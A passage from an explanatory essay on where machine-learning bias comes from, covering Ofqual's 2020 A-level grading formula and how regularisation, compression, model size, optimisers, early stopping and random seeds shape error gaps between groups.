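Teachers gave each pupil an expected grade in each subject and also ranked the pupils. The expected grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%, but the government wanted results to resemble those of earlier years. For classes above a certain size, Ofqual therefore used the teachers' rankings but not their grades. It worked out how many pupils at each school should get each grade and assigned the grades in rank order.

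For a given grade, the share of a school's pupils who should achieve it or better was

P = c + r(q − p)

where c is the share of the school's recent pupils who did so in the same subject. The rest of the formula adjusts for the ability of this year's class. Ofqual used national data to predict results from the pupils' earlier exams, GCSEs taken at 16. The prediction for this year's class is q, the prediction for the earlier classes is p, and r reduces the adjustment when some pupils' GCSE results are missing.

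In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils had earned an A*. The predictions were 6.5% for the current class and 5.2% for the earlier ones, and r was 0.89, so P = 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%. In a class of 35, this gave an A* to the top three pupils. At the other end, the formula predicted that 96.9% would get at least an E, so the pupil ranked 35th got a U, which is a fail. (A final step could move pupils close to a grade boundary, to bring the national totals into line.)

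Contrary to Stinson's account, a school with no earlier A* could in principle get one, because q could exceed p. Suppose such a school has a class of 30, and r is 0.9. Under Ofqual's rounding rule, the top pupil gets an A* only if P is at least 1.67%, which requires q to exceed p by about 1.9 percentage points. In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth by GCSE results went on to an A*, so one such pupil in a class of 30 adds at most 1.2 points to q, which is not enough. The rest of the class would also have to be stronger than in earlier years.

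This is a severe case of missing inputs. The calculation used a pupil's GCSE results only to describe the class as a whole, and for most classes it did not use the grade the teacher expected. Apart from the ranking, no input could distinguish an exceptional pupil from the best pupil in an ordinary year.

Ofqual treated small classes differently, because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. It combined the current class size and the number of past pupils using a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller figure. If the mean was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the formula applied in full. In between, Ofqual blended the teachers' grades with the formula's. For example, with 8 current and 24 past pupils, the mean was 12, and the teachers' grades got a weight of 30%.

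Teachers graded generously, so pupils in classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades did better. In Latin, 72.4% of schools had classes that small, compared with 9.1% in mathematics. Among pupils with GCSE records, the share of A and A* grades exceeded the national prediction by 19.7 points in Latin and by 0.4 points in mathematics.

### Who gained and who lost

Independent schools, which charge fees, gained most at the top grades. The proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose from 43.9% in 2019 to 48.6% in 2020. The proportion rose by 2 percentage points at comprehensive schools and by only 0.3 at sixth-form and further-education colleges, where classes tend to be larger. Tes' *Ofqual unable to see how grading hit schools* reports that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that being unable to standardise very small classes had benefited "private schools in particular".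 He said that Ofqual had known about the problem but had found no solution.

The results by family background are less clear. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides pupils into three groups by the deprivation of the area where they live. The table shows the most and least deprived groups.

| Pupils | A or A*: teachers' grades | A or A*: calculated grades | C or better: teachers' grades | C or better: calculated grades |
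|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived third | 31.4% | 21.0% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| Least deprived third | 39.7% | 28.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% |

Better-off pupils lost slightly more from the calculation at the top grades (11.4 points against 10.4), but poorer pupils lost more at grade C (10.4 points against 8.3). The gap between the two groups at A and A* was slightly smaller than in 2019. Taylor argued to a UK parliamentary committee that pupils from poorer backgrounds did better with the standardised results than they would have without them.

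The evidence supports the claim that independent schools gained more than other schools because the formula applied to fewer of their classes. These figures do not fit Stinson's broader description, in which private-school pupils' grades rose on average and those of pupils at state schools in poor areas fell. Results improved at every type of school compared with 2019, and the calculation raised only about 2% of all entries above the teachers' grades.

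However, the background figures omit about 16% of entries, which Ofqual could not match to records of where pupils lived. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) reports that this information was missing for more than 40% of candidates at independent schools. The comparison therefore leaves out many of the pupils most likely to have gained.

Noden and colleagues also looked at the 10.3% of candidates whose calculated grades were, in total, at least three grades below their teachers' grades. After adjusting for school and choice of subjects, they found no evidence of a link between such a drop and socio-economic background. This suggests that poorer pupils did not lose more than their classmates, which is reassuring about the teachers' rankings. But the formula itself operated at the level of schools and subjects, so an analysis that adjusts for both cannot show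 whether it disadvantaged the schools that poorer pupils attend.

Averages also hide the problem behind the main complaint, which concerned strong pupils at schools with weak results. If a school's past results correctly predict that nobody will get an A* in nine years out of ten, the formula is accurate on average even though it fails the one outstanding pupil in the tenth year. Demographic tables rarely identify such pupils as a group. Ofqual found no evidence that its process had introduced bias, but its comparisons could not detect this kind.

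Calculated grades came out on 13 August 2020. After protests, Ofqual announced on 17 August that every pupil would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. About 68% of candidates then received a higher grade in at least one subject.

### Why the fault was in the model

Stinson rules out the training data as the source of bias because they included every school's exam record, and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. She also thinks it was reasonable to use a school's history to correct for generous marking. She objects that the model tied individual grades to that history in too much detail, although the grades were meant to reflect individual achievement.

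The government had asked for a national distribution of grades similar to that of other years, which made it impossible to accept all the teachers' grades. Grades therefore had to come down overall, but the model specification was much of the reason they came down for particular pupils. It kept the total for each school nearly fixed, which the national target did not require. Ofqual considered regression models before it chose this one, and a model that gave more weight to each pupil's own record could have met the same target.

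The training algorithm is unlikely to have caused the bias, because the calculation hardly had one. Ofqual computed percentages from past results and put them into a formula, which involved no random starting point, early stopping or optimiser.

### Image models of different depth, design and size

Neural networks offer many more choices of specification. Tan and colleagues varied several of them in ordinary training. Depth (the number of layers) and weight decay, a common form of regularisation, had weak or inconsistent effects on the gap between groups. Starting from a pretrained network instead of random parameters, or changing the optimiser, had more consistent effects.

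This is evidence that architecture is not usually the source of bias, but depth is only one aspect of architecture. Two networks with the same number of layers can process an image quite differently.

Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They used open models from 2024 and 2025 without further training for the tasks. The table shows results averaged over five image collections, including the bird photographs.

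| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Average accuracy | Average gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 / 13 / 34 | 68.2% / 69.9% / 70.8% | 3.9 / 5.7 / 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 / 32 / 72 | 77.4% / 72.7% / 78.4% | 2.9 / 7.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 / 12 / 27 | 67.3% / 73.5% / 75.8% | 10.5 / 2.1 / 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 / 90 | 74.5% / 76.0% | 10.1 / 11.1 |

In every family, the largest model was more accurate than the smallest, but the gap between groups did not change consistently with size. It grew steadily in LLaVA, fell sharply and then rose slightly in Gemma, and peaked at a middle size in Qwen. Tan and colleagues conclude that switching families usually improves fairness more than choosing a larger model. But families differ in training data and methods as well as architecture, so the table cannot show that architecture causes the differences in fairness.

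### What regularisation does to a small group

The model with parameters c and b shows why regularisation can hurt a minority. Adding a penalty of λb² to the loss discourages a large adjustment for group B. The higher λ is, the more the model treats everybody alike.

| Penalty λ | c | b | Group A's squared error | Group B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
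| 0.09 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 20.25 |
| Extremely high | 1 | 0 | 1 | 81 |

The penalty formula has no term for fairness or group size, but group B's error is 81 times group A's at every penalty level above zero. Group A has nine times as many examples, so the best compromise leaves the prediction for group B nine times as far from its true value as the prediction for group A.

The same penalty can help group B when its data are scarce. Suppose the true difference between the groups is only 1, and group B has so few examples that the estimate of the difference is typically wrong by 2. A model that uses this estimate has an average squared error of about 4 for group B on new cases, compared with 1 for a model that ignores the difference. If the true difference were 10, ignoring it would give a squared error of 100, much worse than using the noisy estimate. The best penalty therefore depends on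 the size of the true difference and the amount of data, so one penalty may not suit every group.

The effect of a strong penalty also depends on the objective. In the hair-colour experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, it helped the worst group under the worst-group objective but not under the ordinary one.

Data augmentation changes the data, not the model specification, but it often serves the same purpose as regularisation. It adds altered copies of the training images, for example with changed colours or angles, so that the model relies less on accidental details. Tan and colleagues recommend one version, RandAugment, because it improved overall performance on all seven of their tasks. Performance for the worse-served group rose on six tasks and stayed the same on the seventh.

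However, in their results the gap between groups also widened in five of the seven tasks, mostly by less than a point. When the model predicted ethnicity, accuracy for the worse-served gender rose by about 1.4 points, but the other gender gained more, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the measure, since no group was worse off but the gains were unequal.

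### Compressing a trained model

Engineers often shrink a model after training so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer digits, and pruning deletes the parameters that seem to matter least. Either method can leave the average loss almost unchanged while raising the loss for a small group.

Suppose the model's parameters, c = 0 and b = 10, can be stored only as multiples of 4. Then c is unaffected, but b must be rounded to 8 or 12. Group A's squared error remains 0 and group B's rises to 4. The average loss rises by only 0.4, because group B makes up a tenth of the examples.

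Pruning has a similar problem if engineers judge parameters by their effect on the average loss. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the examples and group B makes up 10%. Deleting one parameter would add 2 to the squared error of every example in group A, and deleting another would add 15 to that of every example in group B. The average loss would rise by 1.8 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the engineers would delete the second parameter, even though group B's predictions depend on it.

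Compression can instead reduce accuracy mainly for the majority group, if the parameters it alters mostly affect that group's predictions. Developers should measure each group's error again after compression, because the average error can stay the same even when the error for each group changes.

### Model size and a theory of bias amplification

Adding a second parameter removed group B's error entirely, but larger models are not always fairer. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 finding by Sagawa and others that overparameterised models, which have more parameters than training examples, can do worse on minority groups even as their overall error falls. This happens when the data contain shortcut features, such as a background that usually goes with one type of bird. A large model may use the shortcut for most examples and memorise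 the exceptions, so it fits the training data perfectly but fails on new exceptions.

Subramonian and colleagues developed a theory of when such disparities arise. They define bias amplification differently from most researchers. Their measure compares one model trained on both groups with two models, each trained on its own group:

amplification = (gap in test error with one shared model) / (gap in test error with separate models)

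A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model has widened the gap. If separate models have errors of 2 and 3, and a shared model has errors of 2 and 5, the gap grows from 1 to 3, so the ratio is 3.

The measure isolates the effect of sharing a model, but it has two weaknesses. A shared model with errors of 6 and 6.5 would have a ratio of 0.5, which looks like an improvement even though both groups are worse off. The ratio is also undefined when separate models have the same error for both groups, as they do for groups A and B, because its denominator is zero.

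In the theory, each person has d features, drawn from a normal distribution that may differ between the groups. The true value is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and the weights and the amount of noise may differ between the groups too. The model is ridge regression, which minimises average squared error plus a penalty on large parameters. To study model size, Subramonian and colleagues restrict the model's weights to random combinations of m adjustable parameters, which makes it act as a simplified neural network with one hidden layer.

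Their main theorem gives the expected test error of the shared model for each group s, as the numbers of people, features and parameters all grow in fixed proportion:

R_s ≈ B_s + V_s, where V_s = φ(σ₁²h₁ + σ₂²h₂)

B_s is the systematic part of the error, which remains even without noise. It includes the error from giving both groups the same weights when their true weights differ. V_s is the part caused by noise in the training data. φ is the ratio of features to training examples, σ₁² and σ₂² are the noise in each group's recorded values, and h₁ and h₂ depend on the features, the group sizes, the number of parameters and the penalty.

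V_s depends on the noise in both groups' data, so inaccurate records for one group can increase the other group's errors. This cannot happen with a separate model for each group. A team that finds a high error rate for one group may therefore need to check the quality of the other group's data too.

Subramonian and colleagues draw several conclusions from the theory and from experiments that agree with it:

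- A shared model can amplify bias even if the groups are equal in size and the data contain no shortcut features.
- Having more features than training examples can make amplification worse in overparameterised models.
- Adding parameters does not always remove a difference in error between the groups.
- There may be a best level of regularisation for avoiding amplification, and a best training time.

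Biased data may not fully explain biased models. Balancing the groups and removing misleading correlations may still leave a gap that comes from fitting one model to both groups. The data still matter, because the groups in the theory differ in their features, noise or true weights. The disparity comes from a mismatch between those differences and what the model can represent or reliably learn.

Evidence for the theory comes from artificial data and Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colours. The theory uses simplified networks that are linear, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms may differ in nonlinear networks. The theory is therefore better at showing that size and regularisation can push a disparity in either direction than at predicting the direction for a particular modern network.

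## How training chooses among solutions that fit equally well

With an extra parameter for group B, the small model had a single best solution. The argument that the training algorithm adds no bias works only if every model has a single best set of predictions, but large neural networks often have many.

In a linear model, many solutions can fit the training data equally well. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so each training example gives one equation for the weights. With 1,000 weights and 600 examples, there are too few equations to determine every weight, so if any setting fits the data perfectly, infinitely many do. Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that only some of these solutions work well on new cases.

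Some differences between solutions that fit equally well are harmless. Swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions. The differences matter for bias when two solutions make the same predictions on every training example but different predictions for new people.

Different models can fit the data equally well in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of neighbourhood and high school. Suppose both inputs are 1 for every successful employee in the records and 0 for everyone else. A model that adds w₁ × neighbourhood and w₂ × school then fits perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. An applicant from a poor neighbourhood who attended a good school gets a score of w₂, which could be, for example, 0, 0.5 or 1. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero gives 0.5, because every update changes them equally.

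### A core feature and a shortcut

The choice can also decide whether a model works for a minority. Suppose a model has two inputs. The core feature gives the right answer for everybody. The shortcut feature gives the right answer in the training data but the wrong one for a minority, as gender did for blond men in the hair-colour experiment. There are two training examples, with the core feature written first:

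- inputs (1, 3), label 1
- inputs (−1, −3), label −1

The model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its sign gives the predicted class. The model fits both examples exactly whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The table shows three such solutions and their scores for a minority case, (1, −3), whose true label is 1.

| Solution | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Score for the minority case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.8 |
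| Sign descent from zero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Core feature only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope. The shortcut is three times as large as the core feature in both examples, so its weight always moves three times as far. Starting from zero, gradient descent can therefore reach only one solution, 0.1 × (1, 3). Sign descent ignores the size of the slope and moves every weight by the same amount, so five steps of 0.05 take it to (0.25, 0.25). Both solutions get the minority case wrong, but with different confidence.

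The solution also depends on the starting point and on how the data are prepared. From (0.9, −0.3), gradient descent makes the same total change of (0.1, 0.3) and ends at (1, 0), which classifies everyone correctly. But nobody would pick that starting point without already knowing which feature was the shortcut. If an engineer instead rescales the shortcut to run from −1 to 1, gradient descent from zero gives both features a weight of 0.5, and the minority case gets a score of 0.

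If one minority example is added to the training data, the weights must also satisfy w₁ − 3w₂ = 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both equations. Any algorithm that reaches zero loss will then treat the minority correctly. Either adding the missing example or changing the training algorithm would have removed the original error, so I see no good reason to name only the missing example or only gradient descent as the cause.

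### Small weights and wide margins

For squared error, if many solutions fit perfectly, gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In this example, gradient descent reaches (0.1, 0.3), where the sum is 0.1, compared with 0.125 for (0.25, 0.25) and 1 for (1, 0). The loss function contains no term that rewards small weights, so this is an implicit bias of training.

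Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a similar result for classification with the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the score multiplied by the true label. This loss keeps falling as z rises, so once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, training can always lower the loss by making the weights larger. The weights grow without limit, but only their direction affects the predicted class.

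They proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The nearest examples dominate because an example's effect on the weights shrinks roughly as e⁻ᶻ, where z is its score, so an example with a score of 5 has about 148 times the effect of one with a score of 10. For the two training examples above, the maximum-margin direction is again (1, 3), so the minority case is still on the wrong side of the boundary.

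In the limit of infinite training, the number of examples in each group stops mattering, because a single minority example near the boundary constrains the solution as much as a thousand copies would. This should help small groups, but convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the loss falls as 1/t, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically falls only as 1/log t. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

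Soudry and colleagues stress that the result is specific to gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) reports that Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, converges to a different solution. In the example, this is the equal weighting that sign descent reaches. Adam's solution also depends on how many examples go into each update. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) describes datasets on which Adam converges to gradient descent's solution when it updates on one example at a time.

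### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can represent far more complicated rules than a linear model, but training often produces a simple one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested how strong this tendency is, using images that stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Every image in one class showed a zero and a car, and every image in the other showed a one and a truck, so a network could tell the classes apart by the digit, the vehicle or both.

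Shah and colleagues found that four standard image networks, given images that each contained a digit and a vehicle, used only the digit. Randomly swapping the vehicles hardly changed the networks' scores, while swapping the digits made the scores useless. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone, so they were not too hard to learn.

In another test, on artificial data, a simple feature predicted the label correctly in only 95% of cases, while each of several complex features did so in every case. Networks still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new cases. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the networks reached 100%. If most of the remaining 5% of cases came from one group, that group would bear most of the errors, even though the data contained the information needed to avoid them.

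These datasets were built to make the effect visible, and real features seldom divide so neatly. Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour with several optimisers, but *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later found Adam less prone to it than gradient descent.

Simplicity bias can also harm a group without any shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, built tasks with two equally large groups, one easier to classify than the other, and no association between group and label. Like Subramonian and colleagues, they compared the gap between groups under shared and separate training, here measured in accuracy. For ResNet-18, a common image network, the gap was about 1.19 times as large under shared training as under separate training. For LeNet, an older and simpler network, it was 0.84 times as large, perhaps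 because LeNet did poorly on both groups.

They then trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from FairFace photographs, with equal numbers from each racial category and the same mix of ages in each. It was least accurate on photographs labelled Black, and in all but one comparison with another category, the gap was wider than would be expected from training on each category separately. The gaps narrowed when they included about 1.6 times as many photographs of Black people as of any other category. Sampling the existing photographs of Black people twice as often also helped, but less. So adding data can reduce a gap even when an imbalance in the data did not cause it.

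### How a strong feature starves a weak one

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) propose an explanation for why networks ignore useful features. With the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᶻ), where z is the example's score. This factor falls from 0.5 at a score of 0 to about 0.007 at a score of 5. Once a fast-learned feature has raised an example's score to 5, the example contributes about 75 times less to learning anything else, so the remaining features are "starved" of gradient.

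In their formal definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. The core-and-shortcut example fits this definition, even with squared error. If the shortcut has size s instead of 3, gradient descent from zero gives the core feature a weight of 1/(1 + s²). This weight is 0.5 when the two features are equally strong and 0.1 when s is 3, although the core feature is just as informative in both cases.

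The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* is weaker evidence than it may seem that the training algorithm is the source of bias. It covers very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, and it includes a penalty on large parameters. That penalty leaves only one best solution, so any algorithm that reached it would show the same starvation.

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy also changes the loss instead of the algorithm. It penalises large outputs, which stops the model from becoming so confident about an example that it learns nothing more from it. On the hair-colour task, a version of this penalty, tuned separately for blond and dark hair, raised accuracy for blond men from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

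### The architecture's share

If nearly all the solutions that fit the data are alike, it hardly matters which one the training algorithm finds. In one version of this idea, called the volume hypothesis, parameter settings that do well on new data take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data. The architecture would then be mostly responsible for how well or badly the trained model does on new data.

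One test is to draw networks at random, keep those that fit the training data, and compare them with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using a few examples at a time. Peleg and Hein (2024) did this with up to 32 training examples in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, and the random networks did worse on new data. The method is impractical for larger training sets because a random network almost never fits them.

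In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. They used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how many of the possible networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient-based training over random choice generally shrank as the number of training images grew from 30 to 300 to 600.

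This is serious evidence that the training algorithm matters little, at least when data are plentiful. But Pakman and colleagues measured average accuracy on small image tasks with equally common classes. Two networks with the same average accuracy can still treat a small group differently, and the relevant amount of data for that group may be closer to 30 examples than to 600.

### Stopping before the loss is low

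Stopping training early produced a disparity in the one-parameter model. It can also produce one in the model with parameters c and b, even though that model can predict perfectly for both groups. The table shows each group's squared error when gradient descent starts from c = 0 and b = 0 with a step size of 0.5.

| Steps | Group A's squared error | Group B's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
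| 1 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 53.29 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 11.99 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

Both errors go to zero with enough training. But if training stopped after two steps, group B's error would be 66 times group A's, even though the data are accurate, the objective is sensible and the model can fit both groups.

If training starts from c = 10 and b = 0 instead, group B begins with an error of 0 and group A with an error of 100. After one step, group A's error is 1 and group B's is 81. The favoured group has changed because group A's nine-fold majority dominates the first update.

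Slow learning also weakens the guarantee that a minority example provides. Suppose 99 of every 100 training examples follow the shortcut and one is the minority case (1, −3). The only perfect solution is (1, 0). With a step size of 0.05, the first step of gradient descent brings the majority's scores to within 0.02 of their targets, but the minority case's score gets the right sign only after 163 steps. The average loss would be very low for most of that time.

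Experiments with real networks show similar effects. In Bell and Sagun's image tasks, shared training amplified the gap most near the start, by a factor of around 1.2. The factor then settled slightly above 1. Early stopping would therefore have made the disparity worse, as it did in the hair-colour experiment under the ordinary objective.

### Why the favoured group can change

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the whole course of training mathematically. In its setting, two groups have normally distributed inputs, and each group has its own linear rule for the correct label. SGD trains one linear model for both groups, using squared error on a stream of new examples, one at a time. When the number of input features is very large, the randomness averages out, and Jain and colleagues could solve exactly for each group's error at every moment.

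Different properties of the groups matter at different stages of training. If the groups have different average inputs, the model first learns the direction that separates them, which can act as a shortcut when labels are unevenly distributed within the groups. This favours a group with many examples and a strong majority label. Next, the model improves faster on the group whose inputs vary more. Finally, a group's share of the data multiplied by the standard deviation of its inputs matters most, provided the step size is small.

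The shortcut phase can be very brief compared with the rest of training. In one reported case, the shortcut alone classifies 90% of examples correctly, and the model learns it about 160 times as fast as the true rule. The model eventually abandons the shortcut, but someone who stopped training early would never see that.

The favoured group can also change during training without a shortcut. In another case, both groups have the same average inputs, but group P makes up 80% of the data and has an input variance of 0.1, while group Q makes up 20% and has an input variance of 1. Training starts with small weights. Group Q's larger inputs produce larger predictions from these weights, so its error initially falls about three times as fast. But group Q's best weights are smaller than group P's. As the weights keep growing, they overshoot for group Q, and its error rises again while group P's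 keeps falling. Group P has the advantage at the end because its share of the data multiplied by the standard deviation of its inputs is about 0.25 (0.8 × √0.1), compared with 0.2 (0.2 × √1) for group Q.

The step size can also favour one group. For a single group with variance Δ, Jain and colleagues found that a constant step size η multiplies the lowest achievable error by 1/(1 − ηΔ/2). With η = 0.1, this adds about 5% to the error when the variance is 1, and 0.5% when it is 0.1. A large step size therefore disadvantages the more variable group, however long training lasts.

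Jain and colleagues then tested the theory on real images with small neural networks. One network had to detect whether a handwritten digit was rotated, with the digits 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. Adjusting the groups' brightness and sizes made the favoured group switch during training, and making the labels uneven made it switch twice. In photographs of animals and vehicles, the network did better at first on the brighter group, but later did better on the darker one if that group supplied 80% of the examples. Group size made almost no difference until late in training.

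Their closest test to a real application used CelebA, the celebrity photographs from the hair-colour experiment. They took a pretrained image network and trained only a new final layer. The favoured group switched in several tasks, such as detecting glasses on people with and without bags under their eyes, but not in several others. The theory therefore describes something that can happen in ordinary training, without estimating how often it does.

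### Random seeds and the order of examples

Two training runs with identical data, objective, model and optimiser can still differ, because training involves random choices, including the starting parameters and the order of the examples. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices.

In the one-parameter model, the order of the examples alone can change the result. Suppose each pass through the data contains nine examples from group A and one from group B, and training updates c after every example with a step size of 0.1. If the B example always comes last, c settles at about 2.24 at the end of each pass, and group B's squared error is 60. If the B example always comes first, c settles at about 0.30, and group B's squared error is 94. Further passes do not remove the difference, though smaller steps would shrink it.

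Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effect of starting parameters from that of the order of training examples. They trained small networks to predict income from US census data and measured the gap between men and women in true and false positive rates. In 50 runs they varied the starting parameters and kept the order fixed, and in another 50 they did the reverse.

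The gap rose and fell almost in step across runs that used the training data in the same order, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 across runs that shared only their starting parameters. Order was also the main influence in a second census task and in detecting smiles in photographs.

Predictions were least stable for the smallest group, women with high incomes. The share of them whose predicted class changed at least once late in training was almost twice that of any other group. So even randomness that favours nobody on average makes decisions more arbitrary for people in small groups.

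The most recent training examples had the most influence on the gaps. Ganesh and colleagues gave the same sequence of further examples to 1,000 versions of the model, taken from different runs and stages of training. Within one pass through the data, the versions' gaps became nearly the same. The spread of gaps across successive passes in one run also closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs, so a single run can be used to measure the randomness with less computation.

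An engineer can exploit the influence of the order of training examples. Ganesh and colleagues arranged one extra pass so that its final part contained equal numbers of women with high and low incomes. The pass used the same examples as before but reduced the gap about as well as established methods for reducing bias. Another order, with three low-income women for every high-income woman at the end, widened the gap with little effect on overall performance. This is unusually direct evidence that the training algorithm can cause a disparity. The effect would probably be weaker if the step size shrank towards the end of training.

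### Scatter between runs and a steady tilt

Suppose five training runs give group A an accuracy advantage of 4, −5, 1, −3 and 3 points. The average is zero, so the training process as a whole favours neither group. If the advantages were instead 2, 9, 4, 7 and 3 points, the results would vary by a similar amount between runs, but the process would favour group A over group B by an average of 5 points.

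Random variation between training runs can still produce bias in the moral sense, even though that sense excludes one-off accidents. A company normally deploys only one trained model, so an accident in its training affects everyone the model is used to assess. A group disadvantaged by that model is still harmed, even if another random seed would have favoured it.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found that gaps in speech recognition accuracy between groups varied both randomly, with the training seed, and systematically, with a design choice, the degree of audio compression. They adapted a speech model with 460 hours of recordings, using up to six seeds and five degrees of compression, which controls how much detail reaches the language model. Their main measure was the difference in word error rate between the worst- and best-served ethnic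 groups, divided by the overall error rate. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three degrees of compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this measure and compression for 8.3%. Compression mattered much more than the seed for the gaps by age and gender.

Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem, because error rates on recordings similar to the training data differed by only 0.04 percentage points across the six seeds. On a more varied collection they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on the second.

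Every run began from the same parameters, so the seed could affect only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the order of the examples. Without dropout, 78% of the spread in the ethnicity gap across runs remained. This suggests that the order of the examples was the main source of the spread, though Ginjala and colleagues could not rule out small differences in how the hardware added numbers.

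Despite this variation, Black speakers had the highest error rate at every degree of compression, and this was not the result of a single run. Their error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds, so a single run could badly misstate the size of the disparity. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's influence on most measures, but training for three passes instead of one did not.

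Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found a similar pattern in language models, though they measured cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) rather than disparities between groups. Bias scores varied moderately across three random seeds, but the averages across seeds correlated strongly with the original models' scores.

The training algorithm can produce a consistent bias, and not all scatter in the results comes from the algorithm. In the core-and-shortcut example, gradient descent from zero makes no random choices, so every run ends at (0.1, 0.3) and gets the minority case wrong. Averaging over seeds cannot show whether the update rule contributed to this error, because every run used the same rule.

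## Experiments that change only the update rule

The most direct way to test the effect of an update rule is to train the same model on the same data with a different rule. Most such experiments compare SGD with RMSProp and Adam, two adaptive rules that adjust the step size for each parameter separately.

### How the three rules work

Let w be one parameter, g the slope of the loss with respect to w on the current examples, and η the step size. SGD moves the parameter in proportion to the slope:

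w ← w − ηg

RMSProp also keeps a running average, v, of the squared slope and divides each step by its square root:

v ← γv + (1 − γ)g²

w ← w − ηg / (√v + ε)

A common value of γ is 0.9, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam averages the slope as well as its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

After k steps, m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵏ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵏ), which corrects for both averages starting at zero. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

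Suppose the slope stays at 1.8 for one parameter and 0.2 for another, and η is 0.1. SGD moves the first parameter by 0.18 per step and the second by 0.02. Once v has settled, RMSProp and Adam move both by 0.1. But when a slope keeps changing sign, RMSProp steps back and forth, while Adam hardly moves because its average slope is close to zero.

The division affects parameters differently, but it uses no information about groups. In the one-parameter model, an update computed from all the data moves c towards 1 whatever v is, so group B's squared error would end up around 81 under all three rules. The choice of rule can matter only when one of the three premises fails, for example because training stops early or many solutions fit the data.

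### Smaller disparities with Adam and RMSProp

In *Some Optimizers are More Equal*, Kolahdouzi, Gunes and Etemad (2025) compared the update rules on three image collections. They trained networks to detect happy expressions in CelebA, predict gender in FairFace, and label objects in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They compared results by gender and age in CelebA, by race and age in FairFace, and by gender in MS-COCO.

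Their fairness scores are ratios. If a network recognises 60% of happy men and 80% of happy women, the ratio is 75%. A ratio of 100% means equal rates. The equalised-odds score is the lowest such ratio over all classes, all pairs of groups, and both true and false positive rates. The table gives scores on CelebA for a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With momentum, SGD averages recent slopes as Adam does, but without Adam's division.

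| Groups and score | Adam | RMSProp | SGD | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: equalised odds | 65.2% | 65.2% | 62.7% | 61.1% |
| Gender: equal opportunity | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| Gender: demographic parity | 73.5% | 73.7% | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Age: equalised odds | 72.3% | 72.0% | 68.4% | 67.3% |
| Age: equal opportunity | 99.1% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
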